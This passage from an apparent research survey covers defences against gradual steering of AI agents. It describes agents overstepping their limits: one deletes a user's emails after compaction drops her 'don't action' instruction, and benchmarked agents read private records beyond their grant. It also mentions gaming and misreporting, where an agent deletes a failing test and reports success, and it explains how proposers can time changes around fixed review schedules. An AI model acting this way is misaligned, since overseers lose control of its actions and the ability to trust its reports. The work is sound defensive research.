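Suppose a person's name and employer are public, their role is internal, their location and schedule are confidential, and their contact details are restricted. A complete profile has a total weight of 0.95. After the assistant reveals the name, employer and role, the score is 0.20 × 0.5² / 0.95, or about 0.05. When only the contact details are missing, the score is about 0.44, and revealing them raises it to 1. Squaring the fraction of facts revealed makes the last fact add more to the score than the first five combined, which reflects how much more harmful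 a nearly complete profile is than a few scattered facts.

The denominator causes a problem, though, because it includes every entry in the graph. If the conversation also mentions one public fact about each of nine other people, the score falls from 0.44 to about 0.05, even though the assistant has retracted nothing. A disclosure budget should keep a separate total for each person so that mentioning other people doesn't lower it.

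In the tests, the graph had the largest weight in a sum of three signals. For conversations that collected facts about a person, the sum scored an AUROC of 0.159, so it ranked a harmless conversation above a harmful one about 84% of the time. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the many historical names in the harmless conversations. The program used recognized names as a rough substitute for sensitive disclosures, although facts about Marie Curie are in any encyclopedia and should use almost none of the budget.

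But anchor distance, another of the three signals, seems to have caused most of the poor performance. Removing it raised the AUROC from 0.159 to 0.678. The graph helped somewhat, since the AUROC fell to 0.000 without it.

The weights would be better if they were based on the source of the information. Mishra and colleagues suggest that companies use the confidentiality labels already on their documents, so that a fact from a confidential record starts with a higher weight. They also suggest letting old disclosures fade to save memory in long sessions. This would gradually renew the budget, so a user who waits long enough between questions could keep collecting facts.

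### Combinations that a sum misses

Suppose a company counts the right to create suppliers as 0.1 and the right to approve payments as 0.1, against a budget of 0.4. An agent with only one of these rights has limited opportunity for fraud. An agent with both can create a fictitious supplier and pay it, yet half the budget remains.

Raising both weights to 0.25 would stop the agent from holding the two rights together, but also from combining either right with a harmless permission that has a weight of 0.2. The company could instead weight the whole set, adding extra weight for dangerous pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A list of 30 permissions contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and somebody has to recognize the dangerous ones in advance.

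For well-known pairs, companies already use *separation of duties*, which prevents one party from controlling a sensitive operation alone. *AuthorityLens* (2026) traces it in computer security to Clark and Wilson (1987), and notes that later researchers made it depend on each party's past actions as well as on fixed permissions. For example, an agent might be allowed to create suppliers and approve payments, but never to approve a payment to a supplier it created.

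*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) repeats an industry warning that separation of duties fails when agents can route approvals through one another. A company therefore has to apply the rule to every group of agents that one person can direct. The paper also suggests that software should enforce the rule. Three models instructed to seek approval for dangerous operations still permitted 349 of 447 (78.1%).

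Permitted actions can also combine to leak data. An agent allowed to read a confidential document, write summaries and send email outside the company could email out a summary of that document. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching to each piece of data a list of the places where the agent may send it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result keeps only the destinations on both lists. If a confidential report may go only to internal email, and a news article may go to internal email or a public website, a summary of both may go only to internal email.

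This budget is a set of permissions, and combining data can only shrink it. Because it isn't a number, nobody has to estimate how much of it each action uses. However, the system needs correct lists for every tool, and it tracks only data that visibly passes through its checks. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) takes a related approach, merging the policies of separate tools into one set of controls for the session.

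### Cumulative caps in agent systems

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement of a cumulative cap on an agent. They gave Qwen3-30B, a downloadable language model, a calendar task in which each action was allowed on its own but the total disclosure could exceed what the user had agreed to. They ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions.

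| Guard | Runs that disclosed too much |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the stated purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Stops the agent when total disclosure exceeds the agreed limit | 0 of 60 |

The cap blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 4.9%. The zero violations in the table were expected, because the guard enforced the same limit that defined a violation. Checking actions separately made almost no difference, which is more informative. The need for a cap also depends on the model, since Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

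Pandey and colleagues also identify a kind of disclosure that a ledger can't measure from one run. Suppose a user lets an assistant share which times are free but not why the others are busy. If the assistant offers ten o'clock when a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and eleven o'clock when it is a confidential interview, its choice reveals something about why the user is busy, even though each message contains only a free time. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor can't detect any violation of this type if it examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run.

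Comparing the two runs makes the violation easier to detect. Of nine models that judged the assistant's actions one at a time, eight never blocked an action and the other did so in 3 of 30 trials. When they saw both runs together, eight models detected the violation in all 30 trials and the ninth in 17. Differential privacy avoids the problem because it defines ε by comparing what could happen with and without a given record. An agent's developer can also avoid it by having the assistant write its message from a calendar that shows only free and busy times.

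Other systems cap the resources an agent uses, such as tokens or computing time, rather than changes to a plan. A budget for change needs the same kind of accounting. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system in which each action by a subordinate agent also counts against the budgets of all the agents above it. Otherwise, an agent near its cap could get around it by creating subordinates with new budgets.

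Before an action starts, the system also reserves the largest amount of the budget it might use, then records the actual amount afterwards. This matters when agents work in parallel. If 0.1 of a budget remains and two agents each check that a change of 0.095 will fit, both checks pass, and together the changes exceed the cap. With a reservation, the second agent's request fails. If the system can't tell how much an action used, it counts the full reserved amount.

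An agent shouldn't be responsible for tracking its own budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading models to estimate during a task how much more of their budget they would need. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. General ability correlated only weakly with budget awareness, at about 0.35. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, recommends a cap enforced by the model provider as an outer limit, along with separate enforcement for each agent.

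### Using up the budget on purpose

A budget lets an attacker block legitimate changes by using it up. In the spending example, two pointless raises and reversals are enough. The agent is safe in that its limit is still $1,000, but it can't accept the raise it needs for next week's order.

Giving each person a separate budget prevents one person from blocking the others, but it weakens the cap. If four managers can each raise the limit by 50%, together they can raise it to about five times the original.

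Web browsers face the same choice with a planned standard for measuring advertising without tracking individual users. The browser keeps a privacy budget for each company that asks for data. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that these separate budgets don't guarantee the promised privacy, even if the companies don't cooperate. What one company learns can influence which ads a user sees, and those ads become part of the data another company asks about later. In the worst case, the privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of companies.

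A budget shared by all companies restores the guarantee, but an attacker can register many fake websites and use it up. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore add quotas for the sites that show ads and the sites that sell products, and limit how many sites can draw on the budget after a single user action, such as a click. An attacker then needs real people to use its sites, and registering more domain names helps little. The draft standard has adopted this design.

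An agent's developer could similarly divide a shared budget among verified people rather than accounts, because accounts are easy to create. If four managers each receive a quarter of ln 1.5, each can make one raise of 10%, and a hostile manager can waste only a quarter of the total. However, a manager with a good reason for a 20% raise has to use somebody else's share or ask a person to approve an exception. The ledger should also count only changes that the agent accepts, since an attacker could otherwise use up the budget with proposals the agent would reject.

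## Deriving the decision again from the original goals

Re-derivation means working out what the decision should be now, as if nobody had accepted the earlier proposals. A budget instead stops further change once the total reaches a preset limit, whether or not the changes were needed.

### The procedure

Suppose the spending agent buys parts for a workshop, and a series of small raises has taken its limit to $9,850. A reviewer, which may be a person or a separate program, proceeds as follows:

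1. It sets the accepted state aside. The derivation starts in a new context that contains neither the current limit nor the arguments for earlier raises.
2. It restates the original goal and constraints from the stored reference. Here, the agent should buy the parts that confirmed orders require.
3. It admits only checked facts. Order records and price lists count if the reviewer can get them from a source that the proposer doesn't control. A manager's prediction that prices will rise doesn't count, and neither do past approvals.
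4. It produces a fresh recommendation. The largest confirmed order needs $1,350 of parts, so the reviewer recommends a limit of $1,400.
5. It compares this with the accepted state and finds a difference of $8,450.
6. It keeps the accepted state if the difference is small, or if a checked fact that the derivation missed justifies it. Otherwise, it rolls the difference back.

The reviewer has to make a recommendation before comparing it with the $9,850 figure, because a reviewer who begins by asking whether that figure is reasonable will probably find some justification for it. If the reviewer has already arrived at $1,400, the other $8,450 needs a reason.

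Unlike a fixed radius, re-derivation can accommodate legitimate change. If the workshop's orders have doubled, the reviewer may recommend $2,800, which a cap of 50% above the original would have blocked. Re-derivation can also show that an unchanged limit is now too high. But it doesn't restrict how far the result can be from the original, and the result is only as good as the goal, facts and reasoning behind it.

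Steering can also create facts that influence a later derivation. Suppose somebody uses the raised limit to have the agent sign a contract for $3,000 of parts a month. A later reviewer will find the contract in the records and may conclude that the agent needs a limit of at least $3,000. The reviewer should mark facts that exist only because of earlier accepted changes, and derive the limit once with them and once without them.

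### Why a reminder is not enough

Reminding the agent of its original goal and leaving the conversation as it is would take less work than deriving the decision again, but research on how language models handle long conversations suggests that this works only partly.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. The models often answered too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer.

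With two of the models, the researchers also tried repeating the user's information. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
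| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message gives the model everything it receives in the second row, but the earlier conversation is still in its context. Keeping that conversation lowers GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 18.

Şenol tested the effect of the model's own replies more directly, in an experiment separate from the drift detectors described earlier. Three models solved 48 math problems that arrived in four to nine pieces. In one condition the models saw the whole conversation, and in the other they saw only the user messages.

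| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 |

The gain for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. Counting each problem once per model, there were 34 cases where a model succeeded only without its earlier replies and five where it succeeded only with them. Mistral-7B failed partly because, when its context contained its earlier requests for more information, it tended to keep asking even after the user had supplied everything.

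In the 100-turn dialogues described earlier, Şenol compared the full history with a summary of the current state that a solver had calculated exactly. Accuracy averaged over the whole dialogue was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the summary. When the questions never became harder, accuracy over the last 80 turns was 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary and 0.10 to 0.14 with the history. The summary also shortened the prompt at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

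The summary in this second experiment removed the models' own replies, shortened the context and supplied a correct running total at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much damage the replies did. Much of the gain may come from the solver keeping the total, which left the model to handle only the latest events and question.

### Results on newer models

Models from 2026 still have this weakness, although removing the history doesn't always help. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between whole and divided instructions on five models. When the instruction arrived in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

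The researchers then replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks. Neutral text of the same length as the original replies had almost the same effect as "Acknowledged", so the benefit doesn't come just from shortening the context.

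On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this change fixed 303 of 595 failures and broke 195 of 1,329 successes. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but the programming results suggest that earlier replies often contain useful work. A reviewer should therefore compare the fresh recommendation with the accepted state, as in step 5, rather than automatically replace that state.

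Real conversations show a similar pattern. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a model look for errors and habits that GPT-5.2 carried over from earlier replies, which it found in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). In the most common kind, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had since asked for something else. In one example, a different model was asked to reflect on some code and wrote a new version of it instead.

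When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text, all 96 of the carried-over problems they retested disappeared. This is not very surprising, because a model can't copy an error that isn't in its context. A more useful finding for re-derivation is that one-sentence summaries of earlier replies often worked as well as the full replies or better, whereas deleting the entire history, including the user's messages, made answers much worse.

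*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested frontier models in conversations where users clarified, rejected or revised their requests, and found that performance fell and that the losses could persist or deepen as the dialogue continued. An instruction to return to the original plan is also a revision, so it may not fully take effect within the same conversation.

Researchers disagree about the cause, and training may reduce the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model understands, not to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on divided instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. If developers train future models this way, a new context will help less in ordinary use.

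### Why steering is a harder case

None of these experiments involved steering. The users were honest and their messages together described one task, so the new context in Şenol's math experiment could safely include every user message.

In incremental steering, the user's messages move the agent. If the reviewer removed the agent's replies but kept 25 requests for a higher limit, the new derivation would start with all of the persuasion and none of the agent's earlier doubts. The reviewer has to filter the user's messages too, so the procedure admits only the original goal and checked facts. The experiments support setting aside the agent's own replies, but they didn't test this kind of filter or the rest of the procedure.

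The solver's perfect summary is another difference. An agent that has to write its own summary may report that "the company has approved a limit of $9,850 to meet growing demand." This short summary carries the whole drift into the new derivation. Şenol expects summaries written by the model itself to do less well even without an attacker. A company can avoid the problem for limits, permissions and stock levels by having ordinary software read them from its records. For a plan written in prose, someone other than the agent under review should decide what belongs in the summary.

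### When to review

Between reviews, the agent has only its other safeguards. If it accepts raises of up to 10% and the reviewer checks every tenth acceptance, a $1,000 limit can reach $1,000 × 1.1¹⁰, or about $2,600, before the first review. To keep the rise within 50%, the reviewer would have to check after every fourth raise of 10%, or every fortieth raise of 1%.

It therefore makes more sense to schedule reviews by the total change since the last review than by the number of acceptances. The ledger described in the previous section can supply that total, and a review is due when it reaches a set amount.

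These figures assume that each review removes all of the drift. If some of it survives, through a biased summary for example, later raises build on what remains. Let b be the share of the drift that survives a review, measured in logarithms. Ten raises of 10% add 10 × ln 1.1, or 0.953, so:

- drift before the next review = b × drift before this review + 0.953
- over many reviews, the drift just before each one approaches 0.953/(1 − b)

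| Share of drift that survives each review | Highest limit the raises can approach |
|---|---|
| None | $2,600 |
| Half | $6,700 |
| 80% | $117,000 |
| All | No maximum |

Reviews that each remove only a fifth of the drift still keep it from growing without limit, but the maximum is far too high to be useful. Reviewing twice as often would lower the maximum to about $10,800, while removing half of the drift at each review would lower it to $6,700. Starting each review from a clean point can therefore matter more than reviewing often.

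A fixed schedule is easy to plan for, but a proposer who knows the schedule can raise the limit just after one review, use it, and lower it again before the next. Random reviews prevent this, but they can leave long gaps by chance. If each acceptance has a 10% chance of triggering a review, there is a 12% chance of no review during the first 20 raises, by which time the limit is 6.7 times the original. The company can combine random reviews with a maximum gap.

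The alternative is to review when something happens, such as a request for a dangerous permission. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, describe a system that restarts a conversation when the model becomes less certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favors one:

- entropy at one token = −Σ p × ln p, adding over all possible next tokens
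- the system resets if average entropy in this reply − average entropy in the last reply > τ

At a reset, the model rewrites all of the user's messages so far as a single prompt. A new instance of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from that answer.

Khalid and colleagues compared this trigger with random resets and with a reset after every five pieces of information, using Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions for each of three tasks. The entropy trigger gave the largest gains. On database queries it improved accuracy by 40.0 percentage points, compared with 26.1 for the fixed schedule, but it used 96 resets to the fixed schedule's 44. The result for calls to other software is better evidence that timing matters, because the entropy trigger used the fewest resets there and still gained 12.5 points, against 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random resets. However,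 its lead over the fixed schedule was only two questions in 50. Resetting at every rise in entropy, however small, was no better than waiting for a larger rise and sometimes worse.

ERGO's headline results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 with divided instructions to 75.6 with ERGO, close to the 79.2 it achieved with whole instructions. But the system reset GPT-4o only once per 51 pieces of information, and each question had about six pieces, which works out to roughly one reset for every eight or nine conversations. Even if each reset turned a complete failure into a perfect score, the resets would add about 12 points, half of the reported gain. The scores without ERGO came from an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, so differences between the two setups may explain much of the rest.

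A more basic problem with using this trigger as a defense against steering is that it compares each reply's entropy with the previous reply's, which is another stepwise comparison. An agent can also drift without becoming uncertain, as GPT-4o-mini's increasingly similar replies in Şenol's long dialogues showed. The size of the accumulated change is a better trigger because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

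### Separating drift from random variation

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a difference between the fresh recommendation and the accepted state doesn't prove that the state has drifted. Suppose repeated derivations of the spending limit average $1,400 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $200. The current limit is also $1,400, so there is no drift. If the reviewer intervenes whenever the new figure differs from the current limit by more than $300, a single derivation would cause a false alarm 13% of the time. Over ten reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%.

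The average of several independent derivations has a standard deviation equal to that of a single derivation divided by the square root of their number. With four derivations, it falls to $100, and the false alarm rate falls to about 0.3% per review. If the limit had drifted to $1,900, a single derivation would miss the drift 16% of the time, and the average of four would miss it about 2% of the time.

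The reviewer should fix the number of derivations in advance and use their average or median. If someone can choose among the results, repetition helps the proposer. In this example, the highest of nine derivations would average about $1,700.

Repetition also can't remove an error that all the derivations share. If each one starts from the same biased summary, they will all be wrong in the same way. To test whether the accepted state is affecting the result, the reviewer can run one group of derivations with it in the context and another without it, then check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. Şenol used the same paired design for the math problems.

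Developers can reduce random variation by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. Laban and colleagues measured variation as the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores when it repeated the same task. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, the gap fell from 17.8 points at the default temperature to 2.8 at zero. When the instruction arrived over several turns, the gap was still about 30 points at zero, because a small difference in an early reply can change the replies that follow. Deriving the decision from one complete statement of the goal and facts avoids most of this variation.

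Experiments aren't fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero. Li and colleagues selected 60 conversations and, for each one, picked the change to a single earlier reply that had affected the score most. They then ran each change three times at temperature zero. In 43 of the 60 conversations, the change had the same effect (helping, hurting or making no difference) in all three runs.

### Rolling back the difference

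A reviewer who finds unjustified drift would achieve very little by returning to the previous accepted state. In the spending example, that would only lower the limit from $9,850 to about $8,950. The reviewer should instead set the limit to the fresh recommendation of $1,400.

Changing the limit is easy, but it doesn't recover money that the agent has already spent. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, base the choice of remedy on what the agent did after it left its task:

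- If it only read information, and the cause was a passing mistake, the system can restore an earlier point in the message history and continue from there.
- If it only read information but the cause is still present, such as a document containing false instructions, the agent also needs a record of what went wrong. Otherwise it may read the document again and repeat the mistake.
- If it changed anything outside the conversation, somebody has to repair those changes as well. If even one can't be undone, a person has to take over.

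They call an action irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the information it has at the time of recovery. By this definition, good records can make an action reversible. For example, an agent that overwrites a supplier's bank details can restore the old ones if it saved a copy. Records alone may not be enough to reverse a completed payment, because recovering the money may depend on the recipient's cooperation.

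The framework does not yet include automatic repair. It rolls back the messages if the agent made no outside changes, and otherwise alerts a person.

To find where the drift began, the system works backward from a point supplied by a separate detector, checking whether each step fits the task. It stops when several steps in a row fit. This may suit an agent that suddenly obeys a hidden instruction, but in incremental steering every step can look fitting by itself, so the search may stop almost immediately. Comparing the whole accepted state with a fresh recommendation avoids this problem because the reviewer doesn't need to find the step where the drift began.

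Another cause that remains after a rollback is the person who sent the series of proposals. If the reviewer restores the $1,400 limit and deletes the record, that person can start again with a request for $1,540. Later reviewers should be able to see the record, but they should not start the derivation from it.

The review has to happen before any action that can't be undone. The workshop could require a new derivation before any payment above the original $1,000, whatever the current limit is. The agent could still make small payments without delay, but it couldn't send $9,850 just because the limit had drifted that high.

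### What a review from scratch costs

An agent that accepts 100 proposals, with a review after every ten and four derivations per review, needs 40 derivations. The reviewer can reduce this number by running one derivation first and adding the other three only when the result differs from the accepted state by more than the tolerance. In the example above, a limit that hasn't drifted would then need about 1.4 derivations per review instead of four. However, the first derivation will sometimes land close to a drifted limit by chance, and the drift will continue until the next review.

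Checking the facts and deciding what to do about a difference may take much more work than the computing, especially if people have to do it. Governments have seen this with *zero-base budgeting*, which requires agencies to justify their entire budget instead of only the increase over last year. The US Department of Agriculture tried it for its fiscal year 1964 budget. For *Comprehensive versus Incremental Budgeting in the Department of Agriculture*, Wildavsky and Hammond (1965) interviewed officials who had taken part and found that the exercise took a great deal of work and changed very few decisions.

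Part of the reason was that laws already required much of the department's spending, so officials couldn't seriously consider eliminating it. They also had too little time and information to reassess every program from scratch, and they already knew the previous year's spending, which was hard to set aside. A reviewer that has seen the agent's current limit has the same difficulty ignoring it.

A review that changes little wasn't necessarily wasted, since most of a roughly correct budget should stay the same. Nobody in this case was deliberately shifting the budget in small steps to escape notice, so the case is weak evidence of how often a review would catch steering. It is better evidence of how much work a review takes, and it suggests that a company shouldn't re-derive everything an agent does on a regular schedule. The spending limit and the permission to pay new suppliers may be worth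 deriving again whenever they have changed substantially, but the layout of the agent's monthly report probably isn't.

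## Keeping the reference and the record complete

Re-derivation starts from a stored goal, and a cumulative budget adds up the changes recorded in a ledger. If the stored goal is missing a condition or the ledger is missing changes, the defense that relies on it can run as designed and still give the wrong answer. These omissions occur when an agent summarizes its own history, hands work to another agent or starts a new session.

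### What summaries leave out

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software around it usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The summary is meant to let the agent continue its task, so it tends to keep the goal and the next steps but lose rules about how to work.

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It kept running commands to clear out old mail after she told it to stop. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her account on his weblog.

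In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a scripted message to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction still left 13 sessions with unauthorized deletions, perhaps because some summaries already described the task as deleting emails.

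In a broader test with contexts of about 100,000 tokens, the summarizers kept only 17% of such instructions on average. They kept far more from short contexts, around 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of agent sessions. But compacting while the context is short means compacting more often. If an instruction has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

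*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread a file to see what it was building, but not to recover a rule that existed only in the conversation.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do once a rule is gone. Seven models each received a rule and, later, a request that would break it. They never broke a rule that was still in full view, but after one compaction they broke 30% of them. The violation rate rose by an average of 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, but by only six for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a live database. The models broke one of the organization-specific rules, a $100 limit on purchases, 43% of the time after compaction.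 Spending limits are therefore among the rules that most need protection.

Whether an agent breaks rules can depend more on which model wrote the summary than on which model reads it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

The remedy is to keep the rules out of the text that the software summarizes. Chen copied them back in after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main test. Rules also kept their full effect when they were in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software preserved. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's constraints and store them apart from the summary, and more than 90% survived. Simply telling the summarizer to preserve constraints kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats. The separate program still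 misses some, so the user should confirm the list when a mistake would be serious.

Memory that lasts between sessions has a similar weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes *authority collapse*, in which a memory system keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. For example, "the manager approved $2,000 for this order" might become "the manager approves orders of $2,000." This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each stored memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

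### A record the agent can't rewrite

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called Stability and Safety Governed Memory, or SSGM, that pairs two kinds of memory. The agent uses a working memory that can change. A separate ledger stores the raw observations, and software can add entries to it but can't edit or delete them. The framework defines drift as a cosine distance from a fixed reference:

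- drift after T updates = 1 − cos(E(M), E(K))

M is the working memory after T updates, K is what it should contain, and E turns each into an embedding. Nobody has a perfect copy of K, so in practice the ledger substitutes for it.

Before each update, the system checks the new material against a set of protected facts and rejects anything that contradicts them. After every N updates, it also corrects the working memory by replaying the ledger. Lam and colleagues argue that if each update adds an error of at most ε, drift over T updates can reach T × ε without these corrections but only about N × ε with them, plus whatever error a correction leaves behind. Over 1,000 updates, correcting after every 20 would make the limit about 50 times lower.

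Lam and colleagues haven't tested the framework, but they propose hypotheses for later experiments. Their mathematical argument assumes that total drift can't exceed the sum of the errors, which isn't true of cosine distance. Measuring the angle between the embeddings instead would fix this.

A check for contradictions also misses omissions. A summary that leaves out "don't delete anything until I confirm" doesn't contradict any protected fact, so it passes. Replaying the ledger can restore the instruction if the ledger has the original wording and the correction doesn't summarize it away again.

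The ledger protects against tampering only if the agent can't write to it directly. A separate program should add the entries, and it should change the spending limit only in the same operation that records the change. Otherwise the limit could change without a ledger entry, even if nobody tampered with the existing entries.

To reveal later alterations, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and each new fingerprint depends on the one before:

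- new fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, H(new entry))

If somebody alters the tenth of 25 entries, every fingerprint from the tenth onward changes. But someone who controls the whole ledger could recompute those fingerprints or restore an older copy, as *Elephants Do Not Forget* did with the budget file, so someone else must hold a copy of the latest fingerprint.

The agent shouldn't treat everything in the ledger as current. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that once earlier facts had reversed, agents with append-only memory did worse than agents with no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. If the company replaces a $1,000 limit with an authorized limit of $1,400, the ledger should keep both, but the agent should see only the $1,400 limit.

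### How constraints weaken in delegation

An agent that delegates part of its task usually describes the work to another agent in ordinary prose, and that description can lose a condition, just as a summary can. Li and colleagues use the term *constraint drift* for any process that weakens a safety rule's practical effect as work moves through a system, and they identify five kinds.

| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | Example in a coding task |
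|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary omits or loosens the rule | A ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files |
| Authority | The delegated task widens | Permission to inspect settings becomes permission to edit them |
| Information flow | Sensitive data passes through an internal channel | A secret key appears in a message to another agent |
| Accountability | The log doesn't show why an action was allowed | The log records a deletion but no authorization |
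| Utility-induced | The system gives up a rule to improve its results | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

Authority drift can produce incremental steering without anyone proposing a change. In the workshop, "check the supplier's bank details" could become "make sure the bank details are correct" and then "correct the bank details" as agents pass it on. Each agent compares its task only with the version it received, so the last one has permission to redirect payments.

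To prevent this, the system can pass permissions along in a structured record:

- new agent's permissions = delegating agent's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

The symbol ∩ means a permission must be on both lists, so a chain of handoffs can narrow the original grant but never widen it. In Li and colleagues' design, a program outside the agents also checks every critical action. It confirms that the agent is using the current version of the rules, that the action falls within its delegated permission, and that any data involved may go to the intended destination. The program then records its decision in the hash chain.

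Li and colleagues argue that every critical action that gets through will have valid authorization. This depends on the program detecting every such action and correctly predicting its effects. A single command can have hard-to-predict side effects, so Li and colleagues recommend escalating uncertain cases or running them in isolation.

They tested a reduced version on 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in areas such as healthcare and finance. Without protection, sensitive information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering the output lowered exposure there to 2.9% but did not change exposure in the messages between agents. When the filter also covered internal messages and shared memory, the share of runs with any exposure fell from 68.9% to 5.7%.

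This is good evidence for checking the internal channels. But the researchers applied the filter to old recordings, so the agents couldn't react to the missing information. The test also didn't cover delegated permissions.

### How often agents exceed the original grant

Even without a handoff or outside pressure, an agent may also take more authority than it was given. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* with 648 tasks. The agent could complete each task within its authorization, but each also offered a tempting shortcut that exceeded it. In one example, the agent has to draft a follow-up email using a contact record it already has, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

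The benchmark covers four kinds of boundary: the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long it may continue. Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 runs across 13 models, and some runs used additional planning software. A program identified violations by comparing each tool call with a list, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows seven of the models, run without planning software.

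| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded authorization | Completed it without exceeding authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

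The models that completed the most tasks also exceeded their authorization most often, but the tasks rarely required it. For 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without a violation. Llama-4-Maverick's low violation rate is weak evidence in its favor, because it completed so few tasks. Similarly, planning software reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violations from 61% to 8% of runs, but the success rate among runs without a violation fell from 94% to 23%.

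These rates don't show how often agents exceed their authorization in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks where an agent did so in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the two models in those trials, which may partly explain why it has the highest rate. In a human check of 20 tasks, only 70% had a workable path within the agent's authorization. The benchmark also uses one agent in one session, so it doesn't measure how authority widens through delegation.

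Still, a ledger that counts only accepted proposals would miss these violations, because the agents exceeded their access without proposing to expand it. The ledger therefore also needs to record actions, and the software should refuse tool calls outside the grant. Reading too much data was the most common violation and tended to happen in the first half of a run, so a limit on data access has to apply from the start.

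### Linking steps across sessions and accounts

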